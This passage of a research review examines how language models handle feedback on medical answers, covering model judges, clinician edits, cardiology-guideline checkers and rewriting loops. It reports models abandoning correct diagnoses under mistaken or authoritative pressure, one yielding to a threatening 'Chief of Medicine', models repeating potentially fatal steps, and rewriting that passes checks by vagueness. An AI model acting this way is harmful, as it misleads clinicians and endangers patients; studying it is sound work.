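Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 cases from real conversations with chatbots, in which users had rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake or asked whether the model was sure. A model first removed comments that were matters of taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Gemini resolved 89% of the cases with the user's comment and 70% without it. Qwen resolved 53% with the comment and 26% without it.

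These figures are much less reliable than those for planted errors. When people checked 94 of the automatic judge's verdicts on planted errors, their agreement with it was apparently strong (a kappa of 0.81), but on 63 verdicts from real conversations, kappa was only 0.24. A comment such as "are you sure?" gives a judge little to check a revision against. The judge also counted a case as resolved if the revision did what the user wanted, even though the user could have been wrong.

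### When the judge prefers the unrepaired answer

Earlier research had found that revisions made with users' feedback were no better than revisions made without it, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that the scoring was at fault. For each answer, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare a revision made with feedback and one made without, but did not show it the feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash revised answers containing planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the revision made without feedback better in 37.8% of pairs and the one made with feedback better in 27.2%.

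That could be fair where both revisions had fixed the error, so the researchers picked out the pairs in which only the revision with feedback had fixed it. A good judge should always prefer that revision.

| Errors | Model revising | Pairs | Preferred the repaired answer | Preferred the unrepaired answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
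| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The judge could detect planted errors when nothing else differed, choosing o3's original answer over the flawed version at least 96.6% of the time. But a model that revises without feedback tends to improve the tone and layout instead of fixing the error, and the judge seems to have given those improvements more weight than the error.

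Judges also seem to miss some of the same errors as the models they judge. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it preferred the repaired answer in 87.7% of pairs where it could repair the error without help, but in only 72.2% where it had needed feedback. The results from real conversations are less certain because agreement was low (kappa of 0.24), so some of the "unrepaired" answers may have been fine.

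In any study of clinicians' feedback, a model judge that only picks the better of two answers will tend to undervalue the repairs that needed a clinician. The remedy looks fairly simple, because the same judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified those repairs when it was given the fix. A judge of medical corrections should therefore be given the clinician's comment or a reference answer.

### Feedback that withholds the answer

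Models did less well in an experiment where the feedback could explain the error but not give the answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, with and without extended reasoning, on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Whenever a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini read the correct answer, along with a full solution if there was one, and wrote feedback. A program masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback. The model then tried again, up to ten times.

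Better feedback helped a lot. With it, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 46.7% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But accuracy rose mostly in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the level Jiang and colleagues calculated the models could reach if they used all the feedback. On the competition problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below that level. Another model classified Claude's remaining errors by cause and attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the test, to Claude failing to use clear feedback.

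Some of this resistance is repetition. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told those were wrong. Having a model write 25 answers and discarding any it had already tried raised accuracy, though not to the target. The researchers found no link between resistance and either the model's confidence or how familiar the subject was.

"Resistance" may be too strong a word for the rest. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 4 Scout is asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and answers wheat. The feedback hints that another cereal came first but doesn't name it, and Llama answers wheat again. That hint can't correct a model that has learned that wheat came first, so the repeated error looks more like missing knowledge than resistance to feedback.

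This probably explains much of the contrast with Don-Yehiya's results, where the best comments stated the fix. Clinicians who want a model to correct an answer should state the fix too. For example, "no water under six months" gives the model the age limit, which it would have to recall if told only that "this advice depends on age." Jiang and colleagues retried only wrong answers, so they didn't measure how often feedback turns a right answer wrong either.

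### Doctors who edit and doctors who instruct

Clinicians' own changes to drafts are less tidy than comments on planted errors. In *Editing with AI*, nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a draft by GPT-4o, and telling GPT-4o what to change in its draft. They edited 34 of the 144 drafts by hand and changed 51 using a total of 134 instructions.

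Most of the changes didn't correct mistakes. The researchers counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous statements and 9 rewordings. Doctors shortened long answers, replaced the name of one surgical technique with the one their patients would hear, and changed dollars to rupees. A model that learned from these edits would mainly learn to shorten its answers and adapt them to local patients.

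Some edits also reflect the individual doctor. According to *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), using one clinician's reply to a patient as the draft for another clinician would save only 24% of the editing. The best model's drafts would save about the same amount, 26%. Few-shot examples from several clinicians could therefore give a model conflicting guidance, as the stored corrections did for the same hospital group's chatbot.

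GPT-4o usually followed the doctors' instructions, but the study found five cases in which it didn't do what they intended. It deleted the second sentence when told to remove the third, and removed two sentences too many when told to cut everything "from eating onwards". The failures described were mistakes about where to make a change, not about medicine, and resemble Gemini's trouble with sentence numbers in MedGuards. Quoting the text to be changed would probably prevent most of them. The doctors caught these errors because the program highlighted every change, a safeguard that an unsupervised system would lack.

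An instruction can also work as intended and still leave the answer incomplete. One patient asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye, and the draft wrongly said no. One doctor rewrote this to say that some steps do use needles. Another told GPT-4o to remove the first sentence, which removes the false statement but leaves the question without a direct answer.

Other doctors later rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They judged 14 of the answers written from scratch to be harmful, compared with 7 of the edited answers and 5 of those changed by instruction. Nobody rated the untouched drafts, so the study can't show how much the doctors improved them.

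Doctors also kept some advice they wouldn't have given themselves. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he kept a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". So doctors don't always approve of the answers they leave unedited. Anyone who collects sound answers as examples should ask clinicians to approve them explicitly.

### Do experts still improve strong models' answers?

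When OpenAI built HealthBench, it made a more direct comparison by giving physicians its models' answers and having them try to write better ones. The physicians improved on answers from the models available in September 2024, but on average they did not improve on those from the April 2025 models.

This suggests that general editing by physicians adds little to strong models' answers, at least as HealthBench scores them. But its rubrics give credit for each point an answer covers, and doctors often shorten answers when they edit. A shorter answer may score lower even if it serves the patient better. The average could also hide valuable corrections if physicians fixed a few dangerous mistakes while shortening many sound answers.

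Medical Economics reports the broader argument that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse. Its proponents cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Epocrates, covering what appears to be the same article, notes that two of the article's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. Even if the argument is right on average, it isn't a reason for a model to ignore a physician who has found a specific error. But a larger share of the criticisms a strong model receives will be mistaken, because fewer of its answers are wrong.

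### When the expert is wrong

A model that accepts every criticism will correct many wrong answers but also change many right ones to wrong. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, measured both effects on 308 exam-style medical questions with five options each. GPT-4o answered each question, then read a message saying that its answer was wrong and naming another option.

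When GPT-4o had answered wrongly, the message gave the right option, and some versions included the explanation that came with the question. When it had answered correctly, the message gave a wrong option, and GPT-4o had written the false explanation in a separate conversation.

| Message | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Names an option | 19.6% | 1.2% |
| Adds the physician's rank | 28.3% | 3.8% |
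| Adds an explanation | 93.5% | 31.2% |
| Adds both | 97.8% | 38.7% |

Explanations mattered far more than the expert's rank. In the mathematics studies, by contrast, explanations in worked examples added nothing. An explanation of the case at hand can contain a fact that the model overlooked, or a convincing falsehood.

With explanations, a correct criticism was three times as likely to repair an answer as a mistaken one was to damage it. Feedback would therefore increase the number of right answers if fewer than three quarters of the criticisms were mistaken. If a new error counts three times as much as a repair, the limit falls to one half.

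Strong models give experts many more right answers to object to, so these limits are less generous than they sound. Suppose that a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and an expert correctly explains all 50 errors. At GPT-4o's rates, that repairs about 47 answers. If experts also mistakenly criticized 150 of the right answers, the model would get about 47 of those wrong, which would cancel the gain. The rates are only a guide, since a clinician who is honestly mistaken will probably choose a more tempting wrong option than the average one in this experiment.

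GPT-4o did much worse on harder cases. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model listed possible diagnoses and chose one. A simulated clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and otherwise for a wrong one that the journal's experts had found hard to dismiss.

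| Model | Accepted the right diagnosis | Gave up the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o barely distinguished good arguments from bad ones. It deferred to the clinician 78.5% of the time even when the clinician proposed a diagnosis that no expert would have considered.

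Lopez and colleagues call the reasoning models "dogmatic", which is fair for Qwen but a little harsh on GPT-5. With reasoning, GPT-5 was about four times as likely to accept a right argument as a wrong one, compared with about twice without reasoning. But it also missed most of the repairs. If repairs and new errors count equally, the reasoning version does better only when mistaken criticisms outnumber correct ones by about three to two. Real feedback may be wrong less often than that. The recheck of MedExpert's marks found no error at all behind 28% of them, though it rejected or reclassified many others.

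Asking clinicians for their reasons doesn't protect every model from wrong feedback. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned 45.7% of its right diagnoses when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one and 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without them. Claude may examine an argument more critically than a bare statement, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

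### Rank, numbers and doubt

Models also respond to who is said to give the advice, even when the medical content stays the same. Zhu and colleagues gave models the right answer along with the question and varied only its stated source. Attributing the answer to a medical student lowered Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy by 4.2 points compared with no advice, while attributing it to a specialist raised accuracy by 8.8 points.

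GPT-4o changed 22.0% of its right answers when three physicians agreed on a wrong answer, compared with 1.4% when one physician gave a wrong answer. In a case from *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026), a model kept its right answer about a child's kidney disease through two challenges. It dropped that answer when a "Chief of Medicine" threatened to report the model, and its response cited the chief's 30 years of experience as a reason.

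One sentence in the prompt can instead keep GPT-4o from changing its answer. Zhu and colleagues told it that the current guideline supported its original answer, without showing it the guideline. GPT-4o then changed no more than 1.3% of its right answers, even under pressure from a hospital committee. The same sentence would presumably protect a wrong answer just as well, but they tested it only on right ones.

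Telling the model that the clinician is unsure seems to be a better safeguard. Lopez and colleagues also gave models a clinician's notes with each case and told them to analyse the case independently. When the notes lacked the right diagnosis, GPT-5 without reasoning was less likely to list it (65.1% of runs, against 75.5% with no notes). Adding a remark that the clinician wasn't confident removed this drop, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also recovered. The models still benefited from good notes.

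The remark didn't solve the most serious problem, which was that GPT-5 repeated potentially fatal next steps from the misleading notes. It repeated 40.7% of these steps in at least one of 20 runs, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with the three kinds of warning the researchers tried. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs worked better. Across all 21 model settings, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while retaining about 73% of the helpful steps.

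### What a prompt full of corrections implies about the expert

A few-shot prompt that contains only flawed answers and experts' corrections also implies a track record in which the model is always wrong and the expert always right. In a similar test, Zhu and colleagues told the model before each question how often it and a physician had been right in nine earlier cases. The physician then named an answer without explaining it. Each cell gives the percentage of wrong answers corrected, followed by the percentage of right answers made wrong.

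| Physician's stated record | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 22.7 / 3.1 | 29.9 / 3.1 | 32.2 / 1.6 |
| Right in 0 of 9 | 3.4 / 0.6 | 6.5 / 0.4 | 18.6 / 1.1 |
| Right in 3 of 9 | 6.8 / 1.7 | 15.6 / 1.7 | 16.9 / 1.8 |
| Right in 6 of 9 | 17.0 / 3.9 | 20.8 / 1.9 | 32.2 / 2.5 |
| Right in 9 of 9 | 59.1 / 12.0 | 32.5 / 4.8 | 69.5 / 11.1 |

Telling Claude that the expert had a perfect record more than doubled how often it corrected wrong answers, but also multiplied by seven how often it changed right answers to wrong ones. A record of six out of nine made little difference. The prompts gave only the totals, not the cases, so real examples might have a weaker or stronger effect.

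An older experiment suggests that the examples can teach a model whether to defer to a physician. *Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?* (Sayin, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) tested small models on 445 yes-or-no questions about medical research. The prompts began with a few invented exchanges between a physician and a model, in four versions that varied when the two agreed. When the physician was wrong on every test question and gave a plausible reason, Llama 2 was right at most 5% of the time with any version.

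The accuracy of Meditron, a small medical model, depended almost entirely on how the examples were arranged. With a physician who was always wrong, it ranged from 4% to 99% across arrangements. Under one arrangement, the model scored 93% with this physician and 2% with one who was always right, so it was contradicting whatever the physician said. It had learned from the examples how to respond to the physician and hardly used the medical evidence.

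Current models are far more capable than these, but Claude Sonnet 5's response to a stated record suggests that the risk remains. Adding clinician-approved answers to the prompt would make the implied record less one-sided. A prompt could also include a case where an expert wrongly objected and the model rightly kept its answer. None of these studies tried that, although mistaken objections should be easy to find among the marks that MedExpert's recheck overturned.

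## Cardiology guidelines: errors that the correction itself creates

Software can also raise mistaken objections, and unlike a clinician it can check every sentence of every answer. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had one model check another's answers against guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). They then examined all 606 of the checking model's first objections by hand and recorded what rewriting did to each claim, which is more detail than most studies give on the damage from correction.

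The feedback came from an automatic checker, not from experts' comments on other answers, so this isn't a test of few-shot correction. But a misleading few-shot example could cause similar errors by leading a model to change something that was right.

### Five steps

The 160 questions cover heart valve disease, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), diseases of the heart muscle, and prevention. A hundred of them describe a patient, using details from published case reports, and the other 60 ask for facts such as thresholds. The procedure has five steps:

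1. GPT-5.4 answers in six or seven sentences, without seeing any guideline text. The prompt tells it to be specific and not to hedge.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, splits the answer into single claims. It sets aside claims about the individual patient, which no guideline can confirm.
3. A program retrieves the five guideline passages closest in meaning to each remaining claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable, and gives a one-sentence reason.
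5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer to fix the refuted claims. The new answer goes through the same checks, with at most three rewrites.

The researchers compared four methods of retrieving passages. They divided the guidelines into large or small pieces, and with small pieces they also tried searching only the relevant guideline, or only its relevant section. They ran everything three times, producing 1,920 final answers. Within each run, they used all four methods to check the same draft, so a single error could be flagged several times.

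### What the checker flagged

The table gives the results of the audit, first for every flag and then with repeats of the same claim grouped together.

| What the audit found | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| A real error | 284 | 59 |
| A mistake by the checker, since the claim agreed with the guideline | 235 | 75 |
| A claim that another source supports | 50 | 18 |
| A claim that follows another version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |
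| Total | 606 | 160 |

The audit confirmed only 47% of the checker's flags as real errors. The best setting, which searched only the relevant section, reached 50.6%. Counting every flag as an error would have given about twice as many errors as the audit confirmed.

Most of the real errors were close to what the guideline says. Of the 59 distinct errors, 25 involved a wrong number and 14 involved the strength or logic of a recommendation, such as "is recommended" where the guideline has "should be considered". Six cited part of a guideline for something it doesn't contain.

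The last two groups are more disagreements between references than errors. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from chemistry, in which a simple checker flagged 116 values for the band gap, an electrical property of materials, but 107 of them were correct laboratory measurements. The reference database held calculated values, which tend to be lower. In medicine, such a flag can still be useful if it leads to outdated advice being replaced. Counting the 37 version differences as useful would raise the share of worthwhile flags to 53%.

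The labels depend heavily on one internist, who is one of the study's three authors. The internist approved the questions and reviewed the 62 distinct claims that the audit had provisionally labelled as real errors, rejecting three. The paper describes no such review of the flags labelled as the checker's mistakes. A second clinician might well have changed some labels. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026), two people judged whether a reference supported, contradicted or didn't settle each of 150 medical claims, and they agreed on only 64%.

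### What rewriting did to the flagged claims

| Outcome | Real errors | Right claims wrongly flagged | Claims another source supports | Claims from another version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Turned into an error, or into a different error | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Still flagged after the last rewrite | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
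| Different outcomes in different runs or settings | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 75 | 18 | 8 |

Rewriting fixed 64% of the distinct real errors, but it also turned 20% of the correct claims that the checker had wrongly flagged into errors. It created about two errors for every five it fixed. This ratio was probably better across all the answers, because real errors recurred more often. The checker flagged each real error 4.8 times on average, compared with 3.1 times for each wrongly flagged claim.

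GPT-5.4 did resist some bad objections. It kept 12 of the 75 right claims unchanged, but only one of the 59 wrong ones.

Polat and colleagues split the damage rate into two factors: the share of correct claims that the checker flags, and the share of those flagged claims that rewriting spoils. In the cardiology study, the checker accepted 14,274 claims, so its 235 wrong flags affected less than 2% of the correct ones. If rewriting spoiled a fifth of the wrongly flagged claims, the damage rate was only about 0.3%. That low rate depends on the checker seldom flagging correct claims. If it had flagged 10% of them, the same rewriting would have created about 280 errors, compared with roughly 180 repairs.

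### How a right number becomes a wrong one

Masimov and colleagues leave tracing individual claims to future work, but a hypothetical case can show how correction introduces an error. Pacemakers record bursts of rapid rhythm in the heart's upper chambers, called atrial high-rate episodes, and the ESC guideline sets the threshold for these at 170 beats per minute. Suppose a draft states this number correctly, but one of the five retrieved passages gives a different heart-rate limit for another purpose. GPT-4.1-mini mistakes this for a contradiction and labels the claim refuted.

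GPT-5.4 then receives the claim and the one-sentence reason, with an instruction to fix that problem and keep everything else. As the paper describes it, the prompt doesn't include the passages, so GPT-5.4 can't detect that the other limit belongs to a different subject. If it adopts that limit, the checker may well accept the new claim, because the passage it misread now seems to support it. The loop would then end with nothing flagged and a wrong number in the answer. Depending on the setting, 85% to 95% of correction loops ended with nothing flagged, but this figure doesn't measure how many ended with a correct answer.

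GPT-5.4 could also pass the checker by making the claim vaguer, for example by writing only that the episodes involve "a rapid atrial rhythm". No passage contradicts this, but a clinician can't tell from it which recordings count. Rewriting weakened 36 of the 160 distinct claims, including 17 that agreed with the guideline and 11 that another source supported. Masimov and colleagues call the weakening of those 11 safe, though they note that it removes some content.

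Replacing a specific instruction with a vaguer one isn't always safe. In the advice about the constipated child, "no water under six months" could become "be careful with water for young babies". The new wording isn't false, but a parent could follow it and still give a three-month-old water. A score that counts only false statements would not penalize this change. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends also reporting whether the well-supported content of the original answer survived. K-QA's lists of essential statements would be one way to measure that.

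### Was the reduction tenfold?

The procedure reduced wrong claims about sixfold, from 284 in the drafts to 49 in the final answers. Masimov and colleagues conclude that it reduced errors roughly tenfold, but they compare the 284 wrong claims with the 32 final answers that still contained an error. Of the 49 wrong claims, 26 were original errors that rewriting failed to fix, and the correction itself introduced 17 (35%).

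Even sixfold is too generous, because the 49 include only claims that the checker still flagged at the end, not errors that rewriting created and the checker accepted. The paper also mentions 44 instances of harm from correction. If each left an error in a final answer, correction would account for more than half of the known errors.

The checker also missed some errors in the drafts. To estimate how many, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. The sample deliberately included extra claims that a second model had disputed. After adjusting for this, an estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

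That implies about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, and most of those errors presumably stayed in the final answers. Adding them to the error counts before and after correction changes the result a great deal. Total errors would fall from about 740 to 500, or by roughly a third. The interval for that reduction runs from a fifth to three fifths.

The published share of final answers with an error, 1.7%, is also too low for the same reason. Answers had 7.4 accepted claims on average, so if 3.2% of claims were wrong and the errors were independent, about one answer in five would contain at least one error. The sample didn't include claims labelled unverifiable, which also stayed in the answers.

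All five errors the internist found were small departures from the guideline. Two answers gave the threshold for atrial high-rate episodes as 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another excluded 130 from a blood-pressure target that should have included it. Such errors can still matter when a patient's reading is near the threshold.

### A similar procedure for cancer questions

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) used much the same steps with GPT-4o and cancer guidelines, but with two relevant differences. GPT-4o had guideline passages both when it wrote the answer and when it rewrote a flagged claim, and a radiation oncology specialist wrote four worked examples for most of the prompts, including the one for judging claims.

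These examples had a large effect on the checker:

| Expert-written examples | Wrong claims found | Flags that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 95% |
| One | 62% | 71% |
| Four | 78% | 61% |

This set of 50 answers contained roughly 34 wrong claims. By that count, four examples helped the checker find about 12 more of them but added about 16 false alarms. In the MedExpert experiments, prompts with examples also made models more likely to flag problems. The added false alarms were more acceptable here, because the checker raised almost none without examples and found many more real errors with them.

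Few of the wrong flags led a model to make a correct claim false. GPT-4o made none of its wrongly flagged claims false in three of the four sets of questions, and 17% in the fourth, which used 40 real cases from a tumour board (a meeting where specialists agree on a patient's treatment). Other models did worse on the first set. Llama 3 70B made 50% of its wrongly flagged claims false and MedGemma 27B 44%, though each figure is based on only about ten claims.

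GPT-4o usually spoiled fewer correct claims that had been flagged than GPT-5.4 did in the cardiology study. Seeing the passages may have helped GPT-4o identify these claims as correct, but the questions and the graders also differed.

Across all 215 questions, 41 answers improved and nine got worse. Of these, 20 of the improved answers and three of the worse ones came from the tumour-board cases. One medically trained scientist rated those cases under a physician's supervision, while four physicians rated the second set of cancer questions.

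In an earlier version with almost the same title, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025) reported somewhat different results for the tumour board: 40% of answers improved, 6% got worse, and no correct claims became false. Masimov and colleagues cite that version and say it doesn't measure harm from correction. Unlike their paper, it doesn't trace harm claim by claim, but both versions report falsified claims and answers that got worse.

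Checking against guidelines also didn't always beat self-review. On a separate test of how well answers follow guidelines, GPT-4o gained 2.9 points from criticising and revising its own answer and 1.1 from the guideline check. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, gained 0.8 from self-review and 4.4 from the guideline check, presumably because it lacked more of the facts in the guideline passages.

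### Showing the evidence to the model that rewrites

The simplest safeguard is to give the rewriting model the guideline passage along with the objection. In the chemistry study, models fixed 80% to 97% of flagged errors when the program supplied the correct value from a database. When another detector flagged values without supplying corrections, only 46% of the rewritten values were right.

*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter rule to a program that looks for possible symptoms of bowel cancer in clinical notes. A correction that marks a symptom as present must quote the note. Otherwise, the program changes the finding to absent. A similar rule for medical advice would require the rewriting model to quote the guideline for any new number. That would stop invented numbers, but not numbers quoted from the wrong passage, as with the atrial threshold.

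### More checks and more checkers

Another safeguard is to rewrite a claim only when several checks agree that it is wrong. In the cardiology study, acting only on claims flagged under at least three of the four retrieval settings would still have caught 38 of the 59 real errors, and would have left unchanged 49 of the 75 correct claims that were wrongly flagged.

Masimov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 flagged claims using the same passages. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors but also 113 of the 235 wrong flags. Requiring both models to flag a claim would raise the share of real errors among the flags from 47% to 61%.

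This rule would have prevented 20 of the 44 instances of harm, but it would also have left 50 real errors unrevised, about 32 of which rewriting would probably have fixed. The rule is worthwhile only if preventing a new error matters at least 1.6 times as much as repairing an existing one, which is quite plausible in medicine. GPT-5.4 also wrote the answers, so it may have failed to recognise some of its own mistakes.

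Letting several checkers discuss a text can make them too critical. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of them correct. The published scores imply that DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged about 75% of the correct texts on its own and about 85% after several copies debated them. The texts were unusually hard because the researchers had removed those that every model in an initial group judged correctly, but debate had the same effect on all five models they tried. The researchers suggest that proposing a new error visibly contributes to a debate, while agreeing that a text is correct does not.

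Relevant reference texts worked better than debate and cut DeepSeek-R1's false alarms to about 49%. But these references came from the same sources as the test texts, and a library of journals and clinical guidelines helped less.

Jang and colleagues found no reliable benefit from groups of models either. They compared groups against single models on three clinical tasks and measured how many claims in the models' explanations were false or lacked support. Of 36 comparisons, 12 showed a clear difference, and the group did worse in eight of those.

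The choice of rewriting model mattered more. When given a list of its own flagged errors, GPT-5.4-mini reduced the share of claims that contradicted medical references from 4.2% to 2.0%. Llama-3.2-3B showed no clear improvement, and it introduced new self-contradictions at about twice the rate of the other models. The same automatic judge flagged the errors and scored the new answers, so some of GPT-5.4-mini's gain may reflect that judge's biases.

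### Repeating the whole procedure

Masimov and colleagues recommend running the procedure three times when it is important to find as many errors as possible. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 known errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. But each run seems to have started with a new draft, so an error in one draft may not have been in the other two. If so, three runs would reveal more of the errors that GPT-5.4 tends to make, but not more of the errors in any one answer.

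Vladika and colleagues had the same model judge each claim several times and combined the verdicts, which is closer to what a user would need. This brought no significant gain and found slightly fewer of the errors. A model that misreads a passage will often misread it the same way when asked again.

### Sending disputed claims to a person

Clinicians can use disagreement between checkers to decide which claims to review. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted. The internist found errors in three of those 11, compared with two of 89 undisputed claims. Three errors are very few to base an estimate on, but if the rates held, a clinician who read only the disputed claims would review about one claim for every four answers and find about a third of the missed errors. The other two thirds would be in claims that both models accepted.

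Hooman and colleagues refer a finding to a person if the program hasn't settled it after five rounds, which happened for only 1.5% of 4,033 findings. Compared with a single model, the full procedure raised the share of reported symptoms that were actually in the notes from 76.4% to 84.9%. Correcting a page of advice is much harder than deciding whether a note mentions a symptom, so more claims would probably need a person's review. That person also wouldn't see claims that the checker and the rewriting model had wrongly agreed on.

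Masimov and colleagues estimate that a simple program comparing the numbers and the strength of recommendations in each claim with those in the guideline would have caught four of the five errors that the internist found. The program could also list every number that rewriting had changed, so that a clinician could confirm each change before the patient saw the answer.
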